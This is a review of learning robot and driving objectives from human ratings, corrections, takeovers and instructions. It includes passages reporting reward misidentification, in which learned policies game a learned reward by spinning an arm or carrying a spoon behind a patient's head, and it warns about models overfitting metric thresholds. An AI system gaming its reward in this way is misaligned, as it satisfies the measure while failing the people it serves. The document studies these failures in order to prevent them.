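Poutine and AutoVLA are both *vision-language-action models*, which take in images and text and output a trajectory. Both use a language model from the Qwen2.5 family, and both were trained with reinforcement learning in a final stage. Poutine's reward was the rater score, while AutoVLA's was closeness to the recorded drive. On the hidden test set, Poutine scored 7.986 and AutoVLA 7.556.

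Rowe and colleagues built Poutine in two stages. The model first learned to continue recorded drives, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events, with captions from a larger model. The second stage used only the 479 rated validation frames. In this stage, Poutine generated eight plans for each frame, and training made a plan more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. The size of the adjustment depends on the plan's *advantage*:

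$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for plan $i$. With four plans scoring 8, 7, 5 and 4, the advantages would be 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO.

Xu and colleagues conclude that Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA did, mainly because its reward matched the final score. The difference between the two final scores is weak evidence for this. Poutine already scored 7.91 on the test set before it received any rater reward, which accounts for about 0.35 of the 0.43-point gap. HMVLM also beat AutoVLA, scoring 7.736 without reinforcement learning.

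The two models also differ in their training data, captions and prompts. AutoVLA was trained on the nuPlan and nuScenes recordings instead of the Japanese ones. These differences can affect the score more than the reward does. On the validation set, leaving out the Japanese recordings lowered the first-stage model's score from 8.12 to 7.95, and leaving out the captions lowered it to 7.94. Each drop is about twice the 0.08 points that the rater reward added on the test set.

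Comparing Poutine with its earlier version is more informative, because only the second stage differs. Rowe and colleagues also ran this stage on 416 of the rated frames and tested the result on the other 63, where the score also rose, both for the full model and for a version trained without the Japanese driving data. Ratings seem to improve the rater score a little. To find out whether they help more than a distance reward does, researchers would have to train the same starting model once with each reward.

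Rater rewards don't make up for a weak starting model. *NORD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model in the ordinary way on only 12,000 samples, then used the rater score as a reward on about 450. The model scored 7.709, lower than Poutine's score before its rater reward.

Rawal and colleagues also found a fault in GRPO. It divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so plans that differ by 0.1 points get the same advantages as plans that differ by 4 points in the same pattern. In their tests on NAVSIM, a weak model's plans varied most on difficult manoeuvres such as sharp turns, so the division shrank the learning signal where the model most needed to improve. Standard GRPO raised that model's NAVSIM score from 76.66 to 77.18, while a version without the division raised it to 85.62.

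### Higher scores in 2026

Several models have since surpassed Poutine. The distances in the table are average errors over five seconds, taken from *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Rater score, test set | Distance from the recorded drive |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with learned guidance | 8.135 | Not listed |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | 2.68 m |
| DriveMA | 8.075 | 2.66 m |
| RAP (two versions combined) | 8.043 | 2.65 m |
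| Poutine | 7.986 | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.57 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.556 | 2.96 m |

*DriveMA* (2026) reports a slightly higher score, 8.079, for its larger version. FROST-Drive is the furthest from the recordings but still scores 0.3 points higher than AutoVLA, which again shows that the two measures are only loosely related.

It is hard to tell from this ranking how much the ratings contributed. GGDriver generates 64 candidate trajectories and picks one with a scoring network trained to predict the rater score, yet Sun and colleagues classify it as "imitation learning only". They classify RAP and FROST-Drive the same way, so one can't tell from the label whether those models used ratings.

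GGDriver's improvement has a clearer cause, which is a change in how the network uses camera images. Sun and colleagues started from an earlier planner, DrivoR, which scored 7.783 when they trained it in their setting, and they kept its training losses. For each candidate trajectory, the network now uses the detailed parts of the image that the trajectory would cross, where a pedestrian might be standing. This change raised the score by 0.33 points, about four times the gain from Poutine's rater reward.

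Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, achieved the highest score in the table by adding a small controller to Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1.5 generates written reasoning, which is sometimes wrong, and then produces a trajectory in ten steps. The controller sets how strongly the reasoning affects each step, from no effect to double the usual effect. Seo and Joa trained it on the ratings of 120 validation frames and kept 358 frames for testing.

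| Version of Alpamayo 1.5 | Score on the 358 frames |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8.236 |
| Fine-tuned on the rater score | 8.191 |
| Controller trained on the rater score | 8.303 |

With the same ratings, the controller improved the model slightly, while fine-tuning made it slightly worse. This may be because a controller that adjusts one number per step has less room to overfit 120 frames than a whole trajectory generator. Seo and Joa used these same frames to pick the best of four training stages, but all four beat the unmodified model. Most of the test set score of 8.135 probably comes from Alpamayo itself.

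They also tested a controller in closed loop, in a simulator reconstructed from real drives. It completed 262 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, compared with 252 for the unmodified model. However, the controller's reward measured closeness to the recorded drive, so the result doesn't show that training on ratings makes driving safer.

### Training towards a driving style

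Human preferences can also steer a model towards a particular driving style. An early paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023), used them to make simulated traffic more realistic. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the car's own planning with a method called TrajHF. They argue that a model trained on everybody's driving learns the most common behaviour, so it rarely overtakes assertively, even for a driver who would like it to.

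For each style, Li and colleagues collect drives that fit it. They then reward a generated trajectory for being close to the drive in that style from the same situation:

$$R = -\,w_{\text{avg}}\, d_{\text{avg}} - w_{\text{final}}\, d_{\text{final}}$$

where $d_{\text{avg}}$ measures the average difference in position and $d_{\text{final}}$ the difference at the end. Training uses GRPO, as with Poutine, plus an imitation loss that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Li and colleagues added that loss because the style data are much scarcer than the original training data, and the reward captures only part of what makes driving good.

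This reward makes TrajHF closer to learning from demonstrations than from ratings. People's preferences determine which drives go into the data, but the reward doesn't depend on anyone judging the model's own trajectories. The reward also has the parked-van problem, like any reward based only on distance from a recorded drive. *DriveDPO* (2025) objects that TrajHF aligns driving style without explicitly considering safety. TrajHF does filter out unsuitable trajectories before choosing one, but only after the model has learned the style.

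Li and colleagues report that the training made trajectories more aggressive, as intended, and that the trajectories still met the planning constraints. TrajHF also scored 93.95 out of 100 on NAVSIM, and they credit this to how their network combines camera, laser and motion data. The score is little evidence of what the human feedback achieved, since NAVSIM's rules don't measure whether a driver would recognise or enjoy the style.

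### What a higher score can hide

Plans with the same rater score can differ greatly in safety. Suppose the best-rated trajectory passes a cyclist at 11 m/s with 1.5 m of clearance three seconds into the plan. A plan that leaves 0.6 m is within the sideways limit and earns the same score. The score also depends only on positions at two instants, so a plan could brake hard and speed up again between them without losing points.

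The minimum score of 4 also hides differences between plans. A plan that drives into a wall gets 4, and so does a sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated trajectories. If all eight of a model's plans for a scene get 4, GRPO has no differences in score to learn from, even if some of the plans are much safer than others.

The floor also limits how much a collision can count against a plan. Knox and colleagues' method of indifference points shows how this could affect training. Suppose a parked van might hide a child, and the ratings are as follows:

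| Plan | Nobody there | A child steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 | 0, raised to 4 by the floor |
| Slow down | 8 | 10 |

Slowing when there is no child loses one point for needless braking and another for efficiency. A model that maximised its average score would drive on whenever the chance of a child was below 25%. Without the floor, the threshold would still be about 17%, because a collision can't be scored as hundreds of times worse than hesitation on a ten-point scale. These ratings are invented, but Waymo's raters can see what the other road users did next, so they could well mark down caution that turned out to be unnecessary.

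The scoring is also open-loop because, according to Xu and colleagues, realistic camera simulation takes a lot of computing power. By the critical moment, the recorded car has usually begun to brake or swerve, so a model that receives the car's recent motion may get a hint about the right response that it wouldn't have if it were driving.

A model can also learn to score well without learning the judgement behind the ratings. Guan and colleagues warn that training on rewards may overfit a metric's thresholds, and that preference labels depend on the raters' instructions and on how the scene is framed. Every rated trajectory in this dataset came from a prediction model, so rewarding a planner for matching these trajectories may partly teach it to imitate that model's output, including any patterns the raters had no reason to mark down.

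The hidden test set offers some protection, because Waymo allows only six submissions every 30 days. That is still about 70 a year, and the best result from many attempts is partly due to luck. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

New ratings of the models' own plans would be a better check. Raters could score Poutine's plans from before and after its second stage, without knowing which were which. If they scored the later plans higher, the model would have learned something about good driving as well as where the rated trajectories tend to be.

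## What can corrections, takeovers and instructions teach?

People also react to a machine while it is moving. A worker may push a robot arm away from a laptop, a safety driver may take the wheel, or a passenger may ask the car to slow down. Each reaction is evidence that the person wanted a different motion, but it doesn't show which part of the objective was wrong or by how much.

### How a push changes the weights

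Under *impedance control*, the usual scheme for robot arms that people may touch, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned trajectory when the person lets go. If the arm is carrying a cup too high, the person has to hold it down for the rest of the movement. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the arm's objective is wrong.

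Their robot first estimates the trajectory that the person seems to want, by bending the planned trajectory $\tau_R$ in the direction of the push:

$$\tau_H = \tau_R + \mu A^{-1} u$$

Here $u$ is the force, which is zero except at the moment of the push, and $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the trajectory. The matrix $A$ spreads the bend over neighbouring points while the start and goal stay fixed. The robot then compares the two trajectories on every cost term and changes each weight:

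$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\big[c_i(\tau_R) - c_i(\tau_H)\big]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the step size. If the push lowered a cost term, that term's weight goes up. The robot then replans the trip with the new weights.

Suppose the arm plans to carry the cup 40 cm above the table at three evenly spaced points between start and goal, and someone presses it down by 30 cm at the middle one. With one common choice of $A$, the points on either side move by half as much, so the heights become 25, 10 and 25 cm and the average falls from 40 to 20 cm. The press also twists the wrist, which raises the cup's average tilt from 9° to 27°. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the update is:

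| Cost term | Planned | Corrected | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (1 = 50 cm) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Tilt (1 = 90°) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The robot's objective now favours keeping the cup low for the rest of the trip, including over a second table it hasn't reached. But the weight on tilt has fallen, so the robot is also more likely to spill the coffee, which the person almost certainly didn't want.

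A harder push bends the trajectory further, so someone who shoves the arm in alarm changes the objective more than someone who nudges it. A push can currently teach the arm to keep further from someone's face, but not to slow down near it. Bajcsy and colleagues say that learning preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring what the person intended.

Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tested the method by working beside a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. Left alone, the arm would tilt the cup, carry it too high or pass it over a laptop. Participants did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control. With the learning robot they pushed less hard and for less time, and the motion came closer to the desired one ($p < 0.0001$ for each). They rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for impedance control.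 They found the learning robot no easier to predict, at 4.7 against 4.9.

The researchers chose the desired motion and showed it to participants before each task, and only one weight in each task was wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can convey a known goal by pushing the robot, but it could not show whether the robot would learn what people privately prefer.

### Weights the person did not mean to change

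It is hard to move the hand of a seven-joint arm in one direction without also turning it. The update rule treats every side effect of a push as intended, which is why the weight on tilt fell in the example. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes that a person means to change only one cost term at any moment. The robot updates only the weight on the term whose value changed most. In the example, height changed by 0.4 and tilt by 0.2, so the weight on height rises to 0.4 as before and the weight on tilt stays at 0.5.

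The rule can pick the wrong term. If the press had twisted the cup to an average of 54°, tilt would have changed by 0.5, and the robot would have cut the weight on tilt to 0.25 and learned nothing about height. The choice also depends on how the engineer scales the terms. If a height value of 1 meant 2 m instead of 50 cm, the original press would change height by only 0.1, and the robot would again pick tilt.

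In simulation, a person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body had to correct it at 5.24 time steps on average when every weight could change, and at 3.56 when only one could. Results were more mixed in a study with 12 people. When the weights on both height and tilt were wrong, changing one weight at a time brought the learned weights closer to the right ones. When only the weight on height was wrong, this method protected the cup's orientation better but left the height further from the target. On both tasks, the weights moved in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, they didn't push any less, and the motion during the trip itself was no better overall. They also knew which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced their ratings.

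Neither rule helps when the objective has no term for what the person is pushing to correct. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) examines this case.

Showing people what the robot has learned may help them correct it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which people taught a robot to assemble a chair. Those who saw its current guess on a screen or in a headset could better tell which leg it was trying to fit, and the robot made smaller errors. In the cup example, a display reading "tilt now matters less" would let the person object before the coffee spilled.

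### Reading a takeover as a preference

Nobody can push a car back into its lane by hand, but a driver can take the wheel. The simplest way to learn from this is to assume that, in the situation $s$ where the person took over, their action $a_h$ was better than the action $a_n$ that the software was about to take. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the software chooses action $a$, the logistic formula for comparisons becomes

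$$P(a_h \text{ over } a_n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[\log \pi(a_h \mid s)\, -\, \log \pi(a_n \mid s)]}}$$

Suppose the software assigns a probability of 0.6 to driving on and 0.1 to braking, and the driver takes over and brakes. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the driver's preference for braking a probability of only 1/7. Training raises this probability by making braking more likely relative to driving on.

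When a careful supervisor steps in early, the recordings contain few of the dangerous situations that the software most needs to learn to escape. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use predictions to make up for this shortage. Their system predicts where the car will be over the next second if it keeps the same steering and acceleration, and shows this path as a row of dots. If the dots run into another vehicle or off the road, the human takes over. The system then learns to prefer the human's action over the software's, both at the present position and at the first few predicted ones.

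The number of positions, $L$, is a compromise. If a car is drifting towards a parked lorry, steering gently left is probably still right 0.2 seconds later, but after a full second only hard braking may help. Cai and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the gap in performance between the human and the software is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

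The first error, $\epsilon$, comes from imperfect training. $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the copied preferences differ from what the human would do in the predicted positions, and it grows with $L$. $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the situations in the data differ from those that arise when the software drives alone, and it shrinks with $L$. In the driving tests, looking four positions (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

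Those tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with heavy traffic and a human supervisor holding a gamepad. Each method that learned from takeovers trained for 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of simulated driving. The table compares the new method with six of these methods. "Success" is the share of test drives in which the car reached its destination without help.

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Success |
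|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| Human-AI Copilot Optimization | 6,300 | 11% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |

A system trained only to imitate 20,000 steps of human driving never reached the destination. The best method failed to reach it about five times as often as the human supervisor, who succeeded in 95% of drives.

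The 2,900 steps amount to roughly five minutes at the controls, but the supervisor also had to watch for the other 12 minutes. The dots are meant to make the watching easier.

To find out which part of the method mattered, Cai and colleagues replaced the human with a trained driving program that took over whenever the predicted path was unsafe or too slow. The full method reached an 81% success rate, compared with 42% without the preferences and 4% without imitation of the expert's actions. Two further tasks, in which a robot arm wiped a table and fitted a ring over a peg, also used programs as supervisors. These results are a best case because a program applies its takeover rule consistently, while a human supervisor may get bored or distracted.

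An engineer can also limit what a takeover can change. Pérez-Dattari, Brito and colleagues (2022), in *Visually-guided motion planning for autonomous driving from interactive demonstrations*, let the human override only the target speed. A model predictive controller steers the car and enforces its collision constraints, whatever speed the human teaches it. They report fewer collisions in simulation than with earlier planners that used optimisation alone. However, a supervisor who takes over because the car is too close to a cyclist can only teach it to slow down.

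### Late and mistaken takeovers

Before taking over, drivers often wait to see whether the car will react. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², it would need 100 m to stop. The software doesn't brake, and the driver takes over 40 m from the queue, where stopping requires 5 m/s². The takeover correctly indicates that braking hard at that moment was better than driving on. But the planner should have braked gently three seconds earlier, and the takeover doesn't show that. Extending the preference to predicted positions doesn't help, because those positions come after the takeover.

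*Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats the six seconds before a takeover as bad driving. Its planner scores candidate trajectories, and training lowers the score of what the car was doing at any point in those six seconds, without assuming that any particular alternative would have been better. In the example, the six seconds begin 160 m from the queue, so they include the moment when the car should have started to brake, but also three seconds of good driving. If a child had run out one second before the takeover, at least five of the six seconds would be wrongly marked as bad. Many takeovers in varied situations might average out these errors. A shorter window would mislabel less good driving in some cases but miss the mistake in others.

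*TakeAD* (2025) avoids human delay by having an expert driving program take over under set rules, for two seconds at a time. People then discard the recordings in which the expert crashed, left the route or got stuck. The remaining data are cleaner than data from a fleet of real drivers would be, so a method that works on them may do worse on human takeovers.

People also take over when their own action is no better than the robot's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight experienced robot teleoperators supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In the rest, treating the takeover as a preference for the human's action would have taught the robot nothing useful, or something wrong. *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections as soft guidance.

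The participants tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, so many of their takeovers were responses to delay. Schwager and colleagues describe a driver who kept pressing the accelerator as the car slowed for lower speed limits. A planner that learned from this driver would enter those zones too fast. Engineers could reduce this error by recording the reason for each takeover, or by preventing overrides from weakening legal or safety constraints.

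### When nobody takes over

A driver may leave the car alone without approving of how it drives. *Improving While Deployed* in effect treats non-intervention as approval, because it uses ordinary automated driving as a positive example. *MILE* (2025) models when a person would or wouldn't step in, so that the robot can learn from both. In a user study on a real robot, where people intervened around 30–40% of the time, the model predicted interventions better than always guessing "no intervention", and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

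A lack of takeovers is stronger evidence of good driving when the supervisor is paying attention. Suppose one in ten of a car's passes is too close, and an attentive supervisor takes over in 90% of those and 5% of the rest. If this supervisor doesn't take over, the chance that the pass was too close falls from 10% to about 1%. If the supervisor watches only half the time, it falls only to about 6%, so a planner that assumes full attention would underestimate that chance by a factor of five. A system that learned from the distracted operator's inaction in Tempe would have counted the approach to the pedestrian as good driving until the last second.

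### Questionnaires and safety settings

People can give instructions before a planner makes a mistake. Lim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control with Clearance Constraints from Questionnaires*, ask people before the ride how much room they want. Each question describes one other vehicle by its size, its lane, whether it is ahead or behind, whether it is faster or slower, and what it and the passenger's car are doing. The person picks a distance along the road, in steps of 5 m, or answers "I don't care". These categories allow up to 216 combinations, which would take 36 minutes to answer at ten seconds each.

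The answers become hard constraints. The planner works out the best trajectory for each available manoeuvre, such as moving right behind one car and ahead of another, and then follows the one that stays closest to 60 km/h. Collision avoidance applies separately, so an answer of "I don't care" doesn't permit a crash.

A precise distance in metres may not be what the person meant, because 15 m behind the car in front is a headway of 0.9 seconds at 60 km/h and 2.7 seconds at 20 km/h. The method also treats each vehicle separately, so a passenger who doesn't mind one lorry alongside but hates being between two can't express that.

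Lim and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with sets of answers representing different types of driver, such as aggressive and conservative ones. They measured whether the car stayed within the requested distances, which tests whether the planner follows the answers but not whether the answers were right. To find that out, the people who gave the answers would have to ride in the car, and some would probably change their answers.

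Choosing a single safety setting is far less work. In Syed and colleagues' planner, the user picks a number from 0 to 1, but its meaning depends on the training data. They computed the safety labels from distance to obstacles, and nobody rated how safe the trajectories felt. If the dataset contained only timid driving, even the most risk-tolerant setting would be timid, and the same passenger would need a different setting after engineers retrained the planner on other data.

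### Requests in ordinary language

Most passengers would rather say "I'm late" than fill in a form, and a language model can translate such requests into changes to the planner's objective. The engineer gives the model a list of the planner's cost terms, with their units and current weights, and the model returns new weights or an added constraint. The translation is difficult because a request usually names a result, while changing a weight affects every situation on the route.

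A car behind a cyclist can stay there and lose 6 seconds, or overtake half a metre too close and lose 1 second. If its planner assigns a penalty of 1 per second of delay and 15 per metre of missing clearance, staying behind totals 6 and overtaking 8.5, so the car waits. The passenger then asks it to hurry, and a language model doubles the weight on delay. The totals become 12 and 9.5, so the car overtakes. The passenger asked to save time and may not have seen the cyclist. A hard constraint of 1.5 m clearance that the language model can't change would prevent this, and the request would then affect only speed and acceleration elsewhere.

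The model can also change the weight on the wrong term. For example, it might treat "I feel sick, drive more gently" as a request for less jerk and raise the weight on jerk, which can produce the slow swings that cause motion sickness. These examples follow from how objectives work, not from trial results. A trial would need to let passengers make requests in their own words, ride with the changed weights and say whether the car did what they meant. It would also need to record how much clearance other road users lost.

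### Burden, precision and likely errors

| Signal | Burden | Precision | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Physical effort at each mistake | Good on place and direction, poor on amount | Changes weights the person didn't mean to change; misses timing |
| Takeover | Constant attention, plus the driving itself | Gives one alternative action, without the reason for it | Comes late, is no better than the planner's action, or never comes |
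| Questionnaire | Up to half an hour, once | Exact distances for the listed situations | The stated preference differs from the felt one |
| Safety setting | Seconds | One number for everything | The number means something different to the user |
| Spoken request | Seconds | Names the result, not the amount | Wrong term or wrong size of change; side effects elsewhere |

Of the three, only a takeover can prevent a crash as well as teach, so a test fleet will need takeovers however noisy they are as data. For comfort, corrections and instructions are a better place to start because they are easier to collect, and each can supply information the other lacks. If the person who presses the arm down also says "lower", the robot doesn't have to guess whether to change the weight on height or on tilt, and it can use the push to judge roughly how far to change it.

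## Can human feedback be trusted with safety?

A mistake in a learned safety weight can go unnoticed until it causes an injury, whereas someone who gets a rougher ride because of a mistaken comfort weight may fix it with their next correction. Mistakes in the safety weight can occur even when people answer every question honestly and the learned objective predicts nearly all their answers.

### Cues that merely accompany good motion

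If every clip of the corridor robot shows it passing a person on the left, then passes with more clearance are also further to the left. A cost term for closeness and a cost term for being too far right would therefore explain people's answers equally well. But once the robot can pass on the right, the closeness term ranks a right-hand pass at 1.2 m above a left-hand pass at 0.3 m, while the position term ranks it below that pass and even below hitting the person. More questions about left-hand passes would not show which term the robot had learned.

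This error is called *causal confusion*. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reached for a target, fed a patient with a spoon or scratched a patient's itch. They wrote a true reward for each task and used it to choose the better trajectory in 52,326 pairs. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from those choices, then trained one reinforcement learning program to maximise the learned reward and, for comparison, another to maximise the true reward.

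| Task | Test choices predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower *signed* difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance, so the robot carried the spoon towards the patient's head and behind it. In the reaching task, fast joint movement coincided with slightly higher rewards in the data, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

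These failures occurred even though the answers were perfectly consistent. When Tien and colleagues simulated human errors, such as by flipping one answer in ten, test accuracy stayed high but behaviour got much worse. One learned reward with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It did not help feeding, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the task needs. An engineer could avoid that confusion by supplying the distance between the spoon and the mouth directly.

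The experiment involved no people or vehicles, and its networks learned from detailed measurements instead of a few hand-written cost terms. A planner that learns only a weight on clearance can't confuse left with right, so the results are stronger evidence against learned neural rewards than against learned weights. But they show that accuracy on held-out choices is poor evidence of safety.

A correct reward doesn't guarantee that a program learns the right goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training, so programs can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

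### Optimisers find the errors

A learned objective can also fail through random error, because an optimiser selects trajectories whose costs the objective underestimates. Suppose a familiar manoeuvre has a true cost of 10, which the objective estimates exactly. Unfamiliar manoeuvres have a true cost of 12, but their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner considers 10 unfamiliar manoeuvres, there is a 21% chance that at least one appears to have a lower cost than the familiar one. With 100, the chance rises to 90%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain, so a more thorough search makes the planner more likely to choose a worse manoeuvre.

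Tien and colleagues' reaching task shows this on a larger scale. The learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning arm and 3.4 for competent reaching, but their true scores were −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. The program had therefore successfully optimised the learned reward.

They tried two remedies. The first penalised the program for straying from the kind of motion in the training data. This made behaviour worse, apparently because the penalty came from another neural network, whose errors the program could also exploit. For the second, they ran 50 rounds in which they sampled ten trajectories from the latest program, added comparisons involving those trajectories and continued training. Behaviour remained poor, although they describe this test as preliminary.

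A planner that scores 100 ordinary driving trajectories has fewer chances to exploit an error than a program that trains for a million steps. Restricting the candidate trajectories is therefore a safeguard in itself, though it can exclude an unusual manoeuvre needed in an emergency.

### Preferences that the objective can't express

People may also care about something the objective has no term for. Tien and colleagues tested this by hiding the food from the reward network in the feeding task. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A program trained on the true reward had no information about the food either, yet it succeeded 99.0% of the time, so that information was needed to judge the motion but not to carry it out.

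A robot can sometimes detect that its objective is missing a term. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this by estimating $\beta$, which measures how consistent a person's choices are. They multiply each cost in the maximum-entropy formula by $\beta$ and estimate it together with the weights, whose overall size they hold fixed. Suppose three trajectories have costs of 0, 1 and 2. The probability that a person demonstrates the lowest-cost trajectory is 0.67 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.33 if $\beta$ is 0, so that demonstration is evidence for the higher value. For the highest-cost trajectory, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.33, so demonstrating it favours 0. If the estimate of $\beta$ is low for every possible set of weights, the objective probably lacks something the person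 cares about.

In a test of this, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup past a laptop. The robot's objective had terms for efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When participants were told to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own body, which the objective had no term for, confidence was low for all weights.

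The method failed when the missing preference resembled a known one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently attributed them to a preference for avoiding the laptop. Paths that avoided only the person reduced that confidence, so varied demonstrations help.

For pushes, Bobu and colleagues estimate confidence from wasted effort:

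$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push and $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known cost terms by the same amount. The constant $k$ is the number of joints, and $\lambda$ is the weight on human effort. If someone pushes with a strength of 10 when 9 would have been enough, the bracket is 19. If 3 would have been enough, the bracket is 91 and confidence is about a fifth as high. The robot converts this confidence into a probability $p$ that its known terms explain the push, and scales the weight update by $p$. In the earlier cup example, the push raised the weight on height by 0.2. With $p$ at 0.1, the increase would be only 0.02.

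In a study with another 12 people, the method brought the motion closer to the target when the robot lacked the relevant term ($p = 0.001$) and made no significant difference when it had the term. Participants noticed less unwanted learning but didn't feel the robot understood them better. The method only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing.

Low confidence also has other possible causes, such as a clumsy push or a poor model of how people choose. A very flexible objective can explain almost any single push, so the robot may never register low confidence. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when its confidence is low, an assistive robot could disregard the correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. That would be dangerous if someone were pushing the arm away from their face. Their other suggestion, stopping to ask, is safer whenever a person is within reach.

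### Hazards that nobody asked about

Waymo's search for rare driving events kept about 0.03% of the driving it examined. An engineer who drew 200 questions at random from such driving would have about a 6% chance of including even one of these events. Choosing questions deliberately helps, but only with hazards that someone has thought of or a simulator can produce.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, point out that learning from comparisons to favour ordinary drives over known bad ones treats the ordinary drives as safe, when some may not be. Their method starts with a small set of unsafe trajectories, such as drives through red lights, and a large set that mixes safe and unsafe ones. It learns a cost $c$ that should usually be higher for the unsafe trajectories, then imitates the mixed set while keeping the expected total cost below a limit.

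Burnwal and colleagues report that their method outperformed the best alternative on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8 in simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks. But the learned cost can only reflect hazards that match or closely resemble those in the examples. The limit also applies to the average cost across trips, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally make a very dangerous trip.

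### Learning within hard limits

The most direct protection is to let people's feedback affect only comfort and style, while fixed hard constraints handle collisions, clearance and speed. If the learned part picks up a false cue, the planner still can't choose a trajectory that breaks the constraints. This holds whatever caused the error, because the constraints don't depend on the feedback.

Relying on constraints for safety assumes that they cover the hazard, that the sensors detect it and that a permitted trajectory exists. The limits also have to be acceptable as everyday behaviour, because a planner that puts too little weight on closeness drives right along them.

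Theiner et al. and Krupa et al. both applied learned preferences within hard constraints, but they simulated the person making the choices. DriveIRL used a safety filter with its learned score and drove on public roads, but only for 8.5 miles. These tests show that the approach works technically, but they are too small to measure how much it reduces harm.

A learned constraint gives weaker protection. Ravula and Ramesh trained a barrier that succeeded in 83.8% of attempts with four known obstacle positions, but usually failed when the positions were random. Engineers should therefore base the most important limits on measured distances and speeds where they can.

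### Limiting the learned weights

An engineer can also limit the weights that can be learned from feedback. If the corridor robot's weight on closeness must stay between 2.6 and 10.3, the robot will keep between 1.2 and 1.73 m from the person on a 10 m trip, regardless of the feedback. This protects against careless answers and users who want a dangerously assertive robot. It assumes that the cost terms are right and that the engineer knows a safe range. The range also has to apply to the ratios between weights, since raising every other weight would cancel the minimum on closeness.

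A limit on weights doesn't directly limit the motion, since the same weight leaves less clearance on a shorter trip.

Katz and colleagues used a mild version in their driving study. They wrote each feature so that higher values were better, then allowed no negative weights. This prevents the planner from rewarding a collision outright, but it did not prevent odd behaviour. One of the 15 drivers had chosen many clips of a car reversing, and the best trajectory under that driver's hand-written features began by moving backwards. A weight can also be so close to zero that its term hardly matters, so important terms need a minimum weight above zero.

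### Penalising uncertainty

If the planner keeps a range of plausible objectives, it can avoid trajectories on which they disagree:

$$J_{\text{cautious}}(\tau) = \text{mean}_w\big[J_w(\tau)\big] + \kappa\,\text{sd}_w\big[J_w(\tau)\big]$$

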